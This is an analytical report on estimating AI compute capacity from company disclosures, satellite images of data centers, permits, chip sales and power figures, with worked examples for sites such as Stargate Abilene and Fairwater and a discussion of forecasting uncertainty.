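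Mint counted 88 risk factors across 93 pages of Anthropic's prospectus. According to UA.News, they include delays in power connections, legal challenges to permits, and shortages of chips and equipment. Warnings like these apply to almost any AI company. Outsiders would learn more about timing if Anthropic named the sites at risk and gave the number of megawatts at each.

Private companies have to disclose even less. They must not defraud investors, but they don't have to publish regular accounts. OpenAI has filed for an IPO confidentially and does not plan to list this year, so it can decide which compute figures to publish and when. Yet readers can learn more about the size of its hardware from the single power total it has disclosed than from Anthropic's prospectus of nearly 440 pages.

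### Why plans look large and details stay private

Anthropic told investors that future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to Reuters. Anyone who believes this will expect a company with more compute to earn more, so AI developers have a reason to announce the largest capacity they can defend. Wording such as "up to 5 GW" lets them announce a large figure without committing to reach it.

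Suppliers also benefit from large figures. Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, told investors in September to expect demand from Anthropic of 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028, according to 22V Research (2026). A forecast like this supports Broadcom's share price. Data center developers borrow against a tenant's promise to pay, so a large signed contract can help finance the capacity it describes.

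The same companies have good reasons to hide details. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, invest in it and sell competing AI models. If Anthropic published a breakdown of its compute by chip, each supplier could see how much Anthropic depended on its hardware and might use this when negotiating prices. Figures for individual sites and dates could also help competitors guess when Anthropic could train a larger model.

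Sometimes a company may leave out chip details because it hasn't chosen the chips yet. Global Data Center Hub quotes Anthropic's strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). This lets Anthropic fill a building with whichever chips are best or cheapest when the building is ready. For such a site, it could disclose the power capacity and expected opening date years ahead, but any chip count would be a guess.

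### One project, several counts

Several companies can truthfully report the same hardware. Nvidia can count the GPUs at Colossus 1 as sales, SpaceX as chips it owns and Anthropic as compute it rents. Adding the three figures together would count 220,000 GPUs as 660,000. Double counting can also happen when one cloud company rents from another. The gigawatt that Microsoft says it "added" may include capacity rented from CoreWeave, which CoreWeave has already reported as active.

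Anthropic's TPU projects involve more companies, and their total capacity is harder to work out. Epoch AI identified roughly $35 billion of debt to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems for Anthropic to lease. Five other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 GW of IT capacity, which Anthropic will use through Fluidstack, a data center operator. If these TPUs are going into these buildings, the total is at most 1.43 GW. Adding the two power figures would then count the same capacity twice and give more than 2.4 GW.

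The two debts, by contrast, can be added because one pays for chips and the other for buildings. They total about $50 billion. Adding the chip debt to Anthropic's rent would be a mistake, because the chips' owner uses the rent to repay that debt.

Guarantees can add another large dollar figure to disclosures about the same hardware. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that would buy $63 billion of chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying rent, and could owe up to about $43 billion. That guarantee does not fund any additional chips.

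Forecasts built from announcements are especially prone to double counting. 22V Research used Anthropic's deals to project that the company's capacity would grow from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to more than 30 GW by the end of the decade, but acknowledged that the timing could be imprecise. InterCapital lists about 3.5 GW from Google and Broadcom together for 2027 to 2031. Some or all of this may be part of the demand Broadcom expects from Anthropic, so adding the two could count the same TPUs twice.

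Broadcom's forecast is also ambiguous by itself. Anthropic would have 10 GW of Broadcom's hardware by the end of 2028 if 5 GW and 10 GW are running totals, or 15 GW if they are annual deliveries.

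## Estimating a single site from satellite images, permits and equipment

An analyst without a chip count or power figure for a site can still count its cooling units in overhead images and look up the permits for its generators. Epoch AI relies largely on such evidence for its database of roughly 100 sites, which it estimates contain a little under half of the world's AI compute. The method works best for estimating power capacity. It also dates construction well, but the start of operation less well. Analysts usually can only infer the chips from the site's power and the owner's likely purchases.

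### Finding the site

Most leads on data center sites come from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. The *New York Times*, for example, alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Epoch AI's analysts knew only the county, so they searched satellite images until they found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings they recognised as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, they also came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site nearby.

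From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, except for the cooling units with fans on its roof or around the building, the row of backup generators along its walls, and its substation. American substations are usually open grey lots full of boxes and cables, while Chinese ones often have a roof. According to a report by the Federation of American Scientists, a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. The Federation doubts that anyone can reliably find data centers from images alone, because many of the buildings look too ordinary. A site that nobody has mentioned in public may therefore be missing from the database.

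Permits often contain a site's exact address, but the applicant's name is not always familiar. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy (2025) drafted an air permit for Google's data center in Omaha that listed Westwood Solutions LLC as the applicant.

### Dating construction and first use

Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 have pixels ten metres wide, which is enough to see when a developer clears the land and finishes the roofs. Analysts need pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. Each image this detailed can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars, and Epoch AI lists only five for Stargate Abilene.

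Satellite images can contradict an announcement. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna said that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from 3 April, which showed unfinished foundations. The steel did not seem close to complete until August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

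The start of operation is harder to see. Epoch AI checked satellite images of Huawei's Horinger campus for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured streaks from moving fan blades. At Abilene, it compared the number of cars parked beside each building. These signs show that a building is in use, but not how many of its chips are running.

Thermal cameras can help because working chips give off heat. SynMax (2026), which sells monitoring of industrial sites, flew a drone carrying a thermal camera over Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin on 20 August. An industry database still listed the campus's halls as under construction. Microsoft had already announced in June that the facility was fully operational, so the flight corrected the database but mainly confirmed what the company had said.

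A data center building can look finished long before it operates. Abilene's third and fourth buildings appeared complete from the outside on 24 March 2026, and Epoch AI had expected them to be operating by 1 April. But Oracle posted on 22 April that 200 MW was operational, which was only enough for the first two buildings. Epoch then moved the date to late May, according to its *Changelog*. Even that may have been too early. Cleanview, a firm that also tracks data centers by satellite, reported in its post *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'* (2026) that the two buildings still weren't online in June, citing a Crusoe press release.

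Forecast dates have also tended to be too early. The table compares forecasts that Epoch AI published in November 2025 with later dates, including those in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

| Milestone | Forecast in November 2025 | Later date | Source of later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle passes 1 GW | January 2026 | March 2026 | Cleanview |
| Fairwater's first phase operates | March 2026 | April 2026 | Epoch AI |
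| Abilene passes 1 GW | July 2026 | about November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Fairwater is complete | September 2027 | May 2028 | Epoch AI |

All four forecasts were one to eight months too early. Microsoft announced the date when Fairwater's first phase began operating, but the later dates for New Carlisle and Abilene are estimates, and the one for Fairwater's completion is still a forecast. Microsoft caused part of the delay in Fairwater's completion by redesigning the campus, which no image from 2025 could have shown.

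### From fans to megawatts

A building's cooling equipment limits how much power its computers can use. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. The analyst first identifies the type of unit, because different types need different models. Abilene has air-cooled chillers, for example, each with 24 fans. The next step is to count the units and apply this formula:

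IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting.

Epoch illustrates the model with a Google building in Omaha. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and for this equipment the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The air permit lists a maximum water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which standard industry conversions turn into heat:

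- 144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling tower tons
- 48,160 tons × 4,396 watts per ton = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 per cent, but the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy gives that flow for 14 towers in two buildings, not seven towers in one. Each tower has two cells, and each cell can circulate 5,160 gallons per minute. Seven towers would therefore provide only about 106 MW.

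The 210.5 MW is much more likely to cover both Omaha buildings than to be a twofold overestimate for one. Epoch AI lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, or 158 MW for two, which gives a cooling overhead of 1.33 (210.5 / 158). For one building, the overhead would be an implausible 2.7. The match with the permit therefore probably holds, but for two buildings.

Even an overhead of 1.33 is higher than expected. Epoch says cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power, but at the peak PUE of 1.2 that it usually uses for Google, the two buildings would have only 190 MW of facility power. The towers may have spare capacity, or they may also have to remove heat from the motors of indoor chillers. Epoch's *Methodology* gives no value for the overhead. With an overhead of 1.1, the IT power estimate from the same towers would be 191 MW instead of 158 MW.

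### How accurate the estimates are

Satellite images don't show how fast the fans are designed to turn. Product specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on its operating point. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. When it has compared the model's predictions with another figure, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, they have been between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure.

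Epoch has found the actual cooling capacity in only two cases. The model was nearly perfect in both, but two cases are too few to show how often it fails. Most of the other reference values are themselves estimates. The errors were also larger at first, and Epoch then adjusted the model partly to fit the reference data. The range of 77 to 118 per cent therefore partly reflects how well the model fits sites it was adjusted to, and its errors at new sites could be larger.

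For someone looking up a site, a better guide is the estimate that 80 per cent of IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the database lists 100 MW, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. In a database of 100 sites, about 20 would have larger errors, and a reader can't tell which ones.

The range for a single site can be even wider. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch's calculations for Colossus 1 in Memphis gave roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. The Federation calls the approach "analytically rigorous" but treats the results as approximations. The report's author had worked on Epoch's database, so the assessment is an informed opinion rather than an independent audit.

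Company disclosures sometimes make it possible to check an estimate later. In September 2026 Oracle said that six of the eight Abilene buildings represented 618 MW, or 103 MW each. In response, Epoch AI lowered its projection for the whole campus from 843 to 824 MW, according to *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database. The old projection was only about 2 per cent too high, but Epoch had not had to work from the cooling equipment alone, because Crusoe had already reported 103 MW per building.

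### Permits and company documents

Developers often install enough backup generators to power the whole site at peak load. The total generator capacity listed in the air-quality permit is then a good estimate of facility power. The largest AI data centers increasingly have less backup, so adding up their generators underestimates their power. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the name of the facility's owner.

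Epoch AI used a Texas state filing to date full operation of Abilene's second building to 24 December 2025, the day listed for the completion of four data halls and an office. The building looked unfinished in an image from September and finished in one from January, which is consistent with the filing.

What a company installs can differ from what its permits allow. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the site by April 2025. An estimate of the site's power based on its permits that spring would have missed more than half the turbines. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image from October, by which time xAI had approval for 15 permanent turbines.

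Equipment on the site may supply only part of its power. Cleanview found 360 MW of gas turbines in permit documents for Abilene, less than a third of the campus's estimated facility power. The rest has to come from the grid, so an analyst also needs to look at the substations, whose size can be a rough guide to their capacity. At Colossus 1, the local utility had listed one substation at 150 MW, and a third substation of about the same size suggested another 150 MW. The utility later confirmed that it was building a substation to supply that amount.

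### Comparing sources at Abilene and Colossus 2

Epoch AI compares as many sources as it can because each kind of evidence can be wrong for different reasons. Its six sources for Abilene's facility power are a mix of direct reports of power capacity and results from its cooling and chip models. Epoch chose a figure of 147 MW per building. The highest of the six, 190 MW, is 29 per cent above that, and the lowest, 139 MW, is only 5 per cent below, so if Epoch's figure is wrong, the true one is more likely to be higher than lower.

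The chip count supports a figure near 147 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that Crusoe disclosed 50,000 Blackwell GPUs per building. At 2,090 watts of IT power each, they need about 105 MW, and a peak PUE of 1.4 raises this to 146 MW of facility power. But the chip count is not fully independent evidence, because Crusoe also reported the building's power capacity.

The sources for Colossus 2 were more varied. SpaceX's prospectus described an expansion that would bring the site to about 830 MW of GPU server power, or 946 MW of IT power with the usual allowance for other IT equipment. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* reports that in June 2026 the visible cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. The lowest of the three IT power figures is only about 10 per cent below the highest. The cooling and turbines made it much more credible that SpaceX had completed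 the expansion on time, although they can't show that the chips had arrived.

### When cooling equipment misleads

The cooling model's estimate can be far off if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Fairwater, Epoch AI mistook the large fans of air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW for one building. Epoch AI now lists the building at 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the first estimate, and no longer names the model among its methods for the site.

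The mistake probably arose because the two kinds of equipment can look similar from above but remove very different amounts of heat. A cooling tower evaporates water, which carries away much more heat than air blown over dry metal. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* describes 172 fans at Fairwater, each twenty feet (6.1 metres) across, that cool a sealed water loop. At the Omaha towers' rate of about 7.5 MW per fan, 172 fans would remove 1.3 GW of heat, which is close to the mistaken estimate. Fairwater has 369 MW of IT power, or only about 2.1 MW per fan.

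Epoch noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. An error of 50 per cent would have been easier to miss, especially at a site with no permits online.

Epoch can't use the cooling model on the standard Amazon building, which can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. It has to estimate the building's power from other evidence, such as generators, permits and company statements. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as AI hardware packs more power into each building.

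### From megawatts to chips

Once it has an IT power figure, Epoch AI works out which chips are using the power. Companies sometimes disclose this. When they don't, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner had acquired about three months before the building opened. It assumes Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 for a Google building that opened in early 2026.

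Fairwater's first building shows the remaining steps:

- 369 MW ÷ 2,090 watts per GPU = about 177,000 B200s
- 177,000 B200s × 2.53 = about 447,000 H100e

This is almost exactly the 446,000 H100e in the database. If the building contained H100s, the same power would support only about 254,000 of them, and the site could look the same from above.

Small differences in equipment can help distinguish between similar chips. Abilene's later buildings have the same design as the first two but slightly larger chillers, so Epoch AI infers that they contain B300s, a newer version of the B200 that needs more power. The choice of chip hardly affects the compute estimate here, because each pair of buildings adds about 255,000 H100e with either one.

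The choice mattered far more at Huawei's campus in Wuhu. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's power by 1 per cent, from 199 to 197 MW, and its estimate of the compute by 45 per cent, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. It had previously assumed about 101,000 Ascend 910Cs. It now assumes 23,000, along with two other Huawei models and 84,000 Nvidia H20s.

Epoch AI's estimates of the chips each company owns depend partly on its analysis of data centers, so using them to infer what a site contains can be circular. For example, it estimated xAI's chips from xAI's sites, and that total therefore adds no evidence about what is in those sites. To avoid this, Epoch AI uses only the ownership data that doesn't depend on the sites in question.

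Satellite images also do not always show whether a building is for AI. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's Prometheus campus had included five existing data centers that Epoch thought contained 129,000 H100s, and a tent-like building that it thought was for AI. An industry expert familiar with the project said both assumptions were wrong. Epoch removed the buildings in April 2026, which lowered the campus's projected compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

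In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images have limited value for tracking computing power because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists replies that the images are still useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. Epoch's record supports both positions. Cooling equipment can give a reasonable estimate of a site's maximum power, but the Wuhu and Prometheus revisions support the doubts about chips. Average power consumption is also hard to determine because equipment sized for 100 MW looks much the same at half load.

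Even a correct chip count doesn't show who uses the chips. Cloud companies often keep their arrangements with AI developers secret, and Epoch AI marks uncertain names as "likely" or "speculative". On 30 October 2026, Epoch named Meta as the speculative owner and user of chips at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the data center company QTS. The same day, it replaced many of the Nvidia Rubin chips in its projection for the site with older B300s, which lowered the projected compute from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100e. If the changes are connected, Epoch cut its forecast by 1.4 million H100e, more than the current estimate for all of Abilene, because of a guess about the owner.

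## Estimating totals from chip sales and ownership

A list of data centers can't show how much compute it leaves out, so analysts start with the few companies that sell AI chips. Most of these companies publish accounts every quarter, which lets analysts estimate in turn how many chips were sold, who bought them, how many are running and who uses them. Errors in the early estimates carry through to the later ones.

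### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from "compute", which comes almost entirely from AI chips and the servers they are sold in. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia has told investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated average price to get an approximate number of chips sold.

In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. About 11 per cent came from Blackwell chips and about 13 per cent from the H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market. That leaves roughly $78 billion for the H100 and H200. At an average price of $28,200, that revenue corresponds to about 2.8 million chips, close to Epoch's estimate of 2.7 million for 2024.

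The weakest assumption is the price per chip. Nvidia doesn't publish one, and reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include a share of the server. Epoch's range for 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000, and the same revenue gives 3.1 million chips at the low price and 2.4 million at the high one.

In October 2025, Jensen Huang gave totals of 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell packages outside China, which provide a rare check on the method. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The close match on Hopper is weaker evidence for the method because Epoch had raised its price estimates partly to fit Huang's count. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU. Epoch attributes about $126 billion to Hopper, which would be 5 million GPUs at that price. Epoch's Blackwell count is 15 per cent below Huang's. Epoch suggests several possible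 causes, including price estimates that are too high, but has not settled on one.

Google's TPUs need a different method because Google buys them from Broadcom and has mostly kept them. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in 2025. About 65 per cent came from custom chips, and Epoch attributes roughly $12 billion of that to Google. Epoch then estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit to get a price. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a gross margin of 50 per cent and about $14,300 at 65 per cent. The mix of models affects the chip count even more, since $12 billion would buy 2.9 million TPUv6e chips or 1 million TPUv7 chips.

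Epoch relies on other analysts for Huawei, and their estimates of the company's 2025 output range from 200,000 Ascend chips (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China.

Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. Most of its 90 per cent intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate.

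### From chips to owners

Nvidia seldom says how much each customer buys, but it often tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half. Epoch AI divides this share among the companies using analysts' estimates, which for 2024 are about 21 per cent of data center revenue for Microsoft, 11 per cent for Meta and 8 per cent each for Amazon and Google. It then adjusts the shares until they agree with Nvidia's statements and seem plausible given each company's capital spending. For 2025, it raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent because Meta's spending had grown quickly.

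The weakest assumption here is that the 2024 shares still roughly held in 2025. By Epoch's estimate, Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024, so the analysts' breakdowns don't cover the year in which it sold most of its chips. The evidence is even weaker for Oracle, because only one research firm, Omdia, estimated its 2024 share. Epoch estimated Oracle's 2025 share at 7 to 8 per cent, mainly because Oracle spent about half as much on capital projects as Meta and most of that went to computing equipment.

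Even the 2024 figures are uncertain. At the start of that year, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs, but Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed whether it had kept to its plan.

Epoch AI puts chips it can't assign to a named company in a category called "Other", which includes smaller cloud companies, research laboratories and firms that buy their own chips. Mistakes in the named companies' shares can also affect this category. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent. The same month, it added an estimate of chips smuggled to China; smuggling changes who has the chips but not how many Nvidia has sold.

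After these allocations, the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI explains that two companies' estimated ranges can overlap even when one clearly has more Nvidia chips, because both ranges include the same uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. If the estimate of total sales is too high, both companies' estimates will be too high.

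### From sold chips to working chips

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that still has to assemble the servers and ship them to the buyer. Epoch usually assumes a lag of one quarter, with little evidence beyond CoreWeave's statements about its own installation times. The choice of lag greatly affects the estimated total because sales are growing fast.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the latest worldwide total. It estimates that chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than 13 million of them from Nvidia. About 16 million H100e were working at that date if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. The difference of 4 million H100e is more than twice what OpenAI was using.

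Articles from early 2026, such as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, give an older total that these figures have replaced. The newsletter *Weekly* quotes a July 2026 *New York Times* article that credits Epoch with an estimate of about 20 million AI chips in data centers. The newspaper may have counted actual chips, in which case their total in H100e could be quite different, or it may have repeated the 20 million H100e figure and called the units chips.

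Applying a single lag to every chip can give the wrong total even if the lag is right for the typical chip. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest start almost at once. Suppose sales to date have reached 20 million H100e, three times the total a year earlier. A one-year lag for every chip would give 6.7 million working H100e, but the true figure would be about 11 million because a third of the chips sold in the past year would already be running.

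Long installation delays should eventually reduce sales, since customers won't keep buying chips they can't install. Strong sales are therefore some evidence that installation wasn't badly delayed in the recent past, but they may not reflect current delays.

### From power to users

A cloud company's purchases don't show who rents its chips. To estimate OpenAI's chips, Epoch AI starts from the power capacity OpenAI has disclosed, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch assumes that OpenAI keeps its old chips and that the chips it adds each year match the mix Nvidia sold about a quarter earlier.

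The conversion splits each year's added power among chip types in proportion to the power that Nvidia's sales of each type would need. In Epoch's example, Nvidia sells 1 million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and 1 million A100s that need 1,000 watts each, so the H100s account for 60 per cent of the power. If OpenAI added 100 MW that year, 60 MW would go to H100s and 40 MW to A100s, which is enough for 40,000 of each chip. An A100 counts as about 0.32 H100e, so OpenAI would have gained roughly 53,000 H100e.

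The table applies the same reasoning to the real additions. Its compute figures are the central estimates from Epoch AI's announcement of its data on chip users.

| Period | Power added (MW) | Compute added (H100e) | H100e per added MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2023 | 200 | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 400 | 283,000 | 710 |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 1,357,000 | 1,040 |

The last column reflects changes in Nvidia's product line. An H100 provides 688 H100e per megawatt of IT power and an A100 about half that, so the first row suggests a mixture of the two. The 2024 figure is close to the H100's alone, and the 2025 figure lies between the H100's and the GB200's, which is 1,210.

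The estimate for the whole fleet at the end of 2025 can be approximated by hand. Epoch's model gives OpenAI about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell, leaving aside the A100s:

- 1.48 Hoppers and 1 Blackwell need 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 = about 4,240 watts
- together they provide 1.48 + 2.53 = about 4.01 H100e
- 1,900 MW ÷ 4,240 watts = about 448,000 such groups
- 448,000 × 4.01 = about 1.80 million H100e

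That is roughly 663,000 Hoppers and 448,000 Blackwells. Epoch's full model also includes A100s and allows for a small chance that OpenAI meant facility power. It gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that OpenAI gets the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers. As one of the largest users, it may get new chips sooner. If all the chips it added in 2025 had been GB200s, it would have added about 1.57 million H100e instead of 1.36 million. A longer lag would also mean that more of the new power went to older chips. Uncertainty about the lag alone could lower the estimate of OpenAI's compute per megawatt by 17 per cent or raise it by 16 per cent.

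Epoch's power model and its model based on OpenAI's cloud spending give similar estimates for the end of 2025, but for the end of 2024 the spending model gives 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the power model. The ranges overlap, and Epoch prefers the power model because it doesn't require guessing how quickly spending rose within each year.

Anthropic's total has a weaker basis. The main source for its power capacity at the end of 2025 is an OpenAI memo to investors, which put it at 1.4 GW. OpenAI may have wanted its rival to look small, but the spending reports suggest that Anthropic's capacity was even lower. Its cloud bill in 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, while its power capacity in the memo was about 75 per cent of OpenAI's. Growth late in the year or cheaper chips could explain the difference. Epoch estimates Anthropic's total at 1.19 million H100e, with a range of 842,000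 to 1.72 million.

Epoch estimates the compute available to Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory as a share of what each parent company owns. It calls its range for Meta's laboratory, 33 to 80 per cent of Meta's working compute, "pretty rough".

### What site lists miss

The central estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI developer and the Google and Meta laboratories add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is 38 per cent of the 16 million H100e working worldwide if the lag is one quarter. The other roughly 10 million H100e were used for other work, such as recommending posts, running freely available models or serving cloud customers. Much of this hardware may be in ordinary-looking buildings that attract less attention than the campuses where companies train frontier models.

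Comparing a company's total with a site list also shows how much of its hardware the list is missing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campuses in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi, held about 1.03 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Amazon disclosed 1.4 million in total, which leaves around 370,000 for its other sites.

Before that disclosure, Epoch had estimated the total from the campuses by guessing what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips they held and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. Its first published estimate was 2.5 million chips, and a later version gave 1.9 million. The later version implies that the two campuses held 54 per cent of all Trainium2 chips. Measured against Amazon's total, they held about 74 per cent. Epoch's count for the campuses may have been roughly right, but Epoch overestimated how many chips were elsewhere.

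### A dataset with 10 per cent coverage

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Heim and two colleagues, is an earlier attempt to list systems one by one. They searched the web and existing lists for AI supercomputers, then looked up each system's chips, owner, location and start date. Their main sources were company announcements, a dataset of notable AI models and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that relies on voluntary submissions. A system qualified if it was on a single campus and, when it started operating, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer.

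The search found 501 systems from the start of 2019 to February 2025, and 225 older ones. To measure growth, the researchers kept the 389 systems from 2019 or later they were confident were operating, and fitted trends to the 57 of those that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started.

They found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled about every year. The hardware for xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, cost about $7 billion. Companies' share of the total performance in the dataset rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance and China had 15 per cent.

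The dataset covers about 10 per cent of the combined performance of all AI chips made until 2025. It covers about 15 per cent for the largest companies' chips and includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. It is therefore more informative about the leading systems than about the rest.

The public sector's share is probably too high, because coverage is low and the missing systems don't resemble the listed ones. A system gets onto the list only if someone has written about it, and public laboratories often publicise their supercomputers. Google used its TPUs almost entirely internally and said little about where they were, so the dataset has few of them.

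Country shares can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the dataset covered 12 per cent of American compute, 5 per cent of Chinese compute and 10 per cent of everyone else's. Overall coverage would still be about 10 per cent, but the true shares would be 61 per cent for the United States and 29 per cent for China. The researchers acknowledge that coverage is uneven but believe the overall distribution is broadly representative.

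This problem affects the growth trend less, as long as companies haven't become more or less open about their largest systems. The trend also depends on the starting year. The researchers found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, and could not tell whether these were the largest until 2021 or whether they had missed others. They left these systems out of the trend because their data from before 2019 was too limited.

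### From coverage to a world total

Epoch's database of AI data centers has much better coverage. By comparing the compute at its sites with its chip sales data, Epoch AI estimated that the database included 46 per cent of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Dividing 1 by the coverage gives the ratio of all working compute to tracked compute:

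| Coverage | Total ÷ tracked | Untracked H100e for every 100 tracked |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.3 | 27 |
| 46% | 2.2 | 117 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 233 |

The world total could therefore be 1.3 to 3.3 times what Epoch tracks, which would mean the database is missing anywhere from about a fifth to more than two thirds of the world's compute.

The database listed 15.1 GW of IT power for 96 sites in November. At an assumed average of 1,000 H100e per megawatt, those sites would have about 15 million H100e, and the world would have about 33 million (range 19 to 50 million). Epoch used the chip sales estimates to calculate the database's coverage, so this total is not an independent check on them. If Epoch has overestimated sales, its coverage figure is too low and the multiplier is too high.

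The database omits some compute by design. It leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, with a few exceptions, and mostly prioritizes large sites. Epoch warns that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

The 46 per cent is also a worldwide average, and most of the listed sites are in the United States. Epoch accepts smaller sites in other countries to compensate, but if coverage is still lower abroad, adding up the listed sites by country would overstate the American share.

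## How missing data affects forecasts of AI compute

Forecasters usually project AI compute in one of two ways. They start from the compute that exists today and apply a growth rate, or they add up the sites that companies are building:

- by growth: future compute = present compute × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time in months)
- by site: future compute = IT power of all sites open by the target date × H100e per megawatt

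To estimate a world total from a list of sites, the forecaster also divides the list's total by the share of world compute that the list covers. Each method needs figures that companies seldom disclose.

### What forecasters have to assume

The growth method starts from an estimate of the compute in operation, which depends on the assumed lag between a chip's sale and its first use. About 16 million H100 equivalents (H100e) were in operation at the end of 2025 if the lag is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. At growth of 2.6 times a year, these estimates reach 42 million and 31 million by the end of 2026, so the gap widens from 4 million H100e to more than 10 million, although the percentage error stays the same.

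The starting figure for a single site can also be wrong. In spring 2026, Epoch AI estimated Stargate Abilene's current capacity at 0.6 GW. After Oracle's post of 22 April, Epoch AI halved the estimate to about 0.3 GW of facility power. Any projection that applied a growth rate to the earlier figure would have been too high by a factor of about two.

The site method requires guessing which chips a site will use, which the owner may not have chosen yet. OpenAI's seven US Stargate sites have over 9 GW of planned capacity, which Epoch AI estimates is enough for the equivalent of 20 million H100s. Epoch had a disclosed number of GPUs only for Abilene. It estimated compute at the other six sites from their power and the trend in energy efficiency of leading chips. With Abilene's current chips, 9 GW of facility power would provide only about 8 million H100 equivalents, so most of the projected compute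 depends on chips becoming more energy-efficient.

### How fast the largest sites are growing

A June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. A similar Epoch AI analysis in September found that IT power doubled every ten months, a growth rate of 2.3 times a year.

Compute doubles every 7 months and power every 10, which implies that compute per megawatt doubles roughly every 23 months (1/7 − 1/10 = 3/70 of a doubling per month). Nvidia's chips improved at a similar pace. The GB200, released two years after the H100, provides 1.76 times as many H100e per megawatt.

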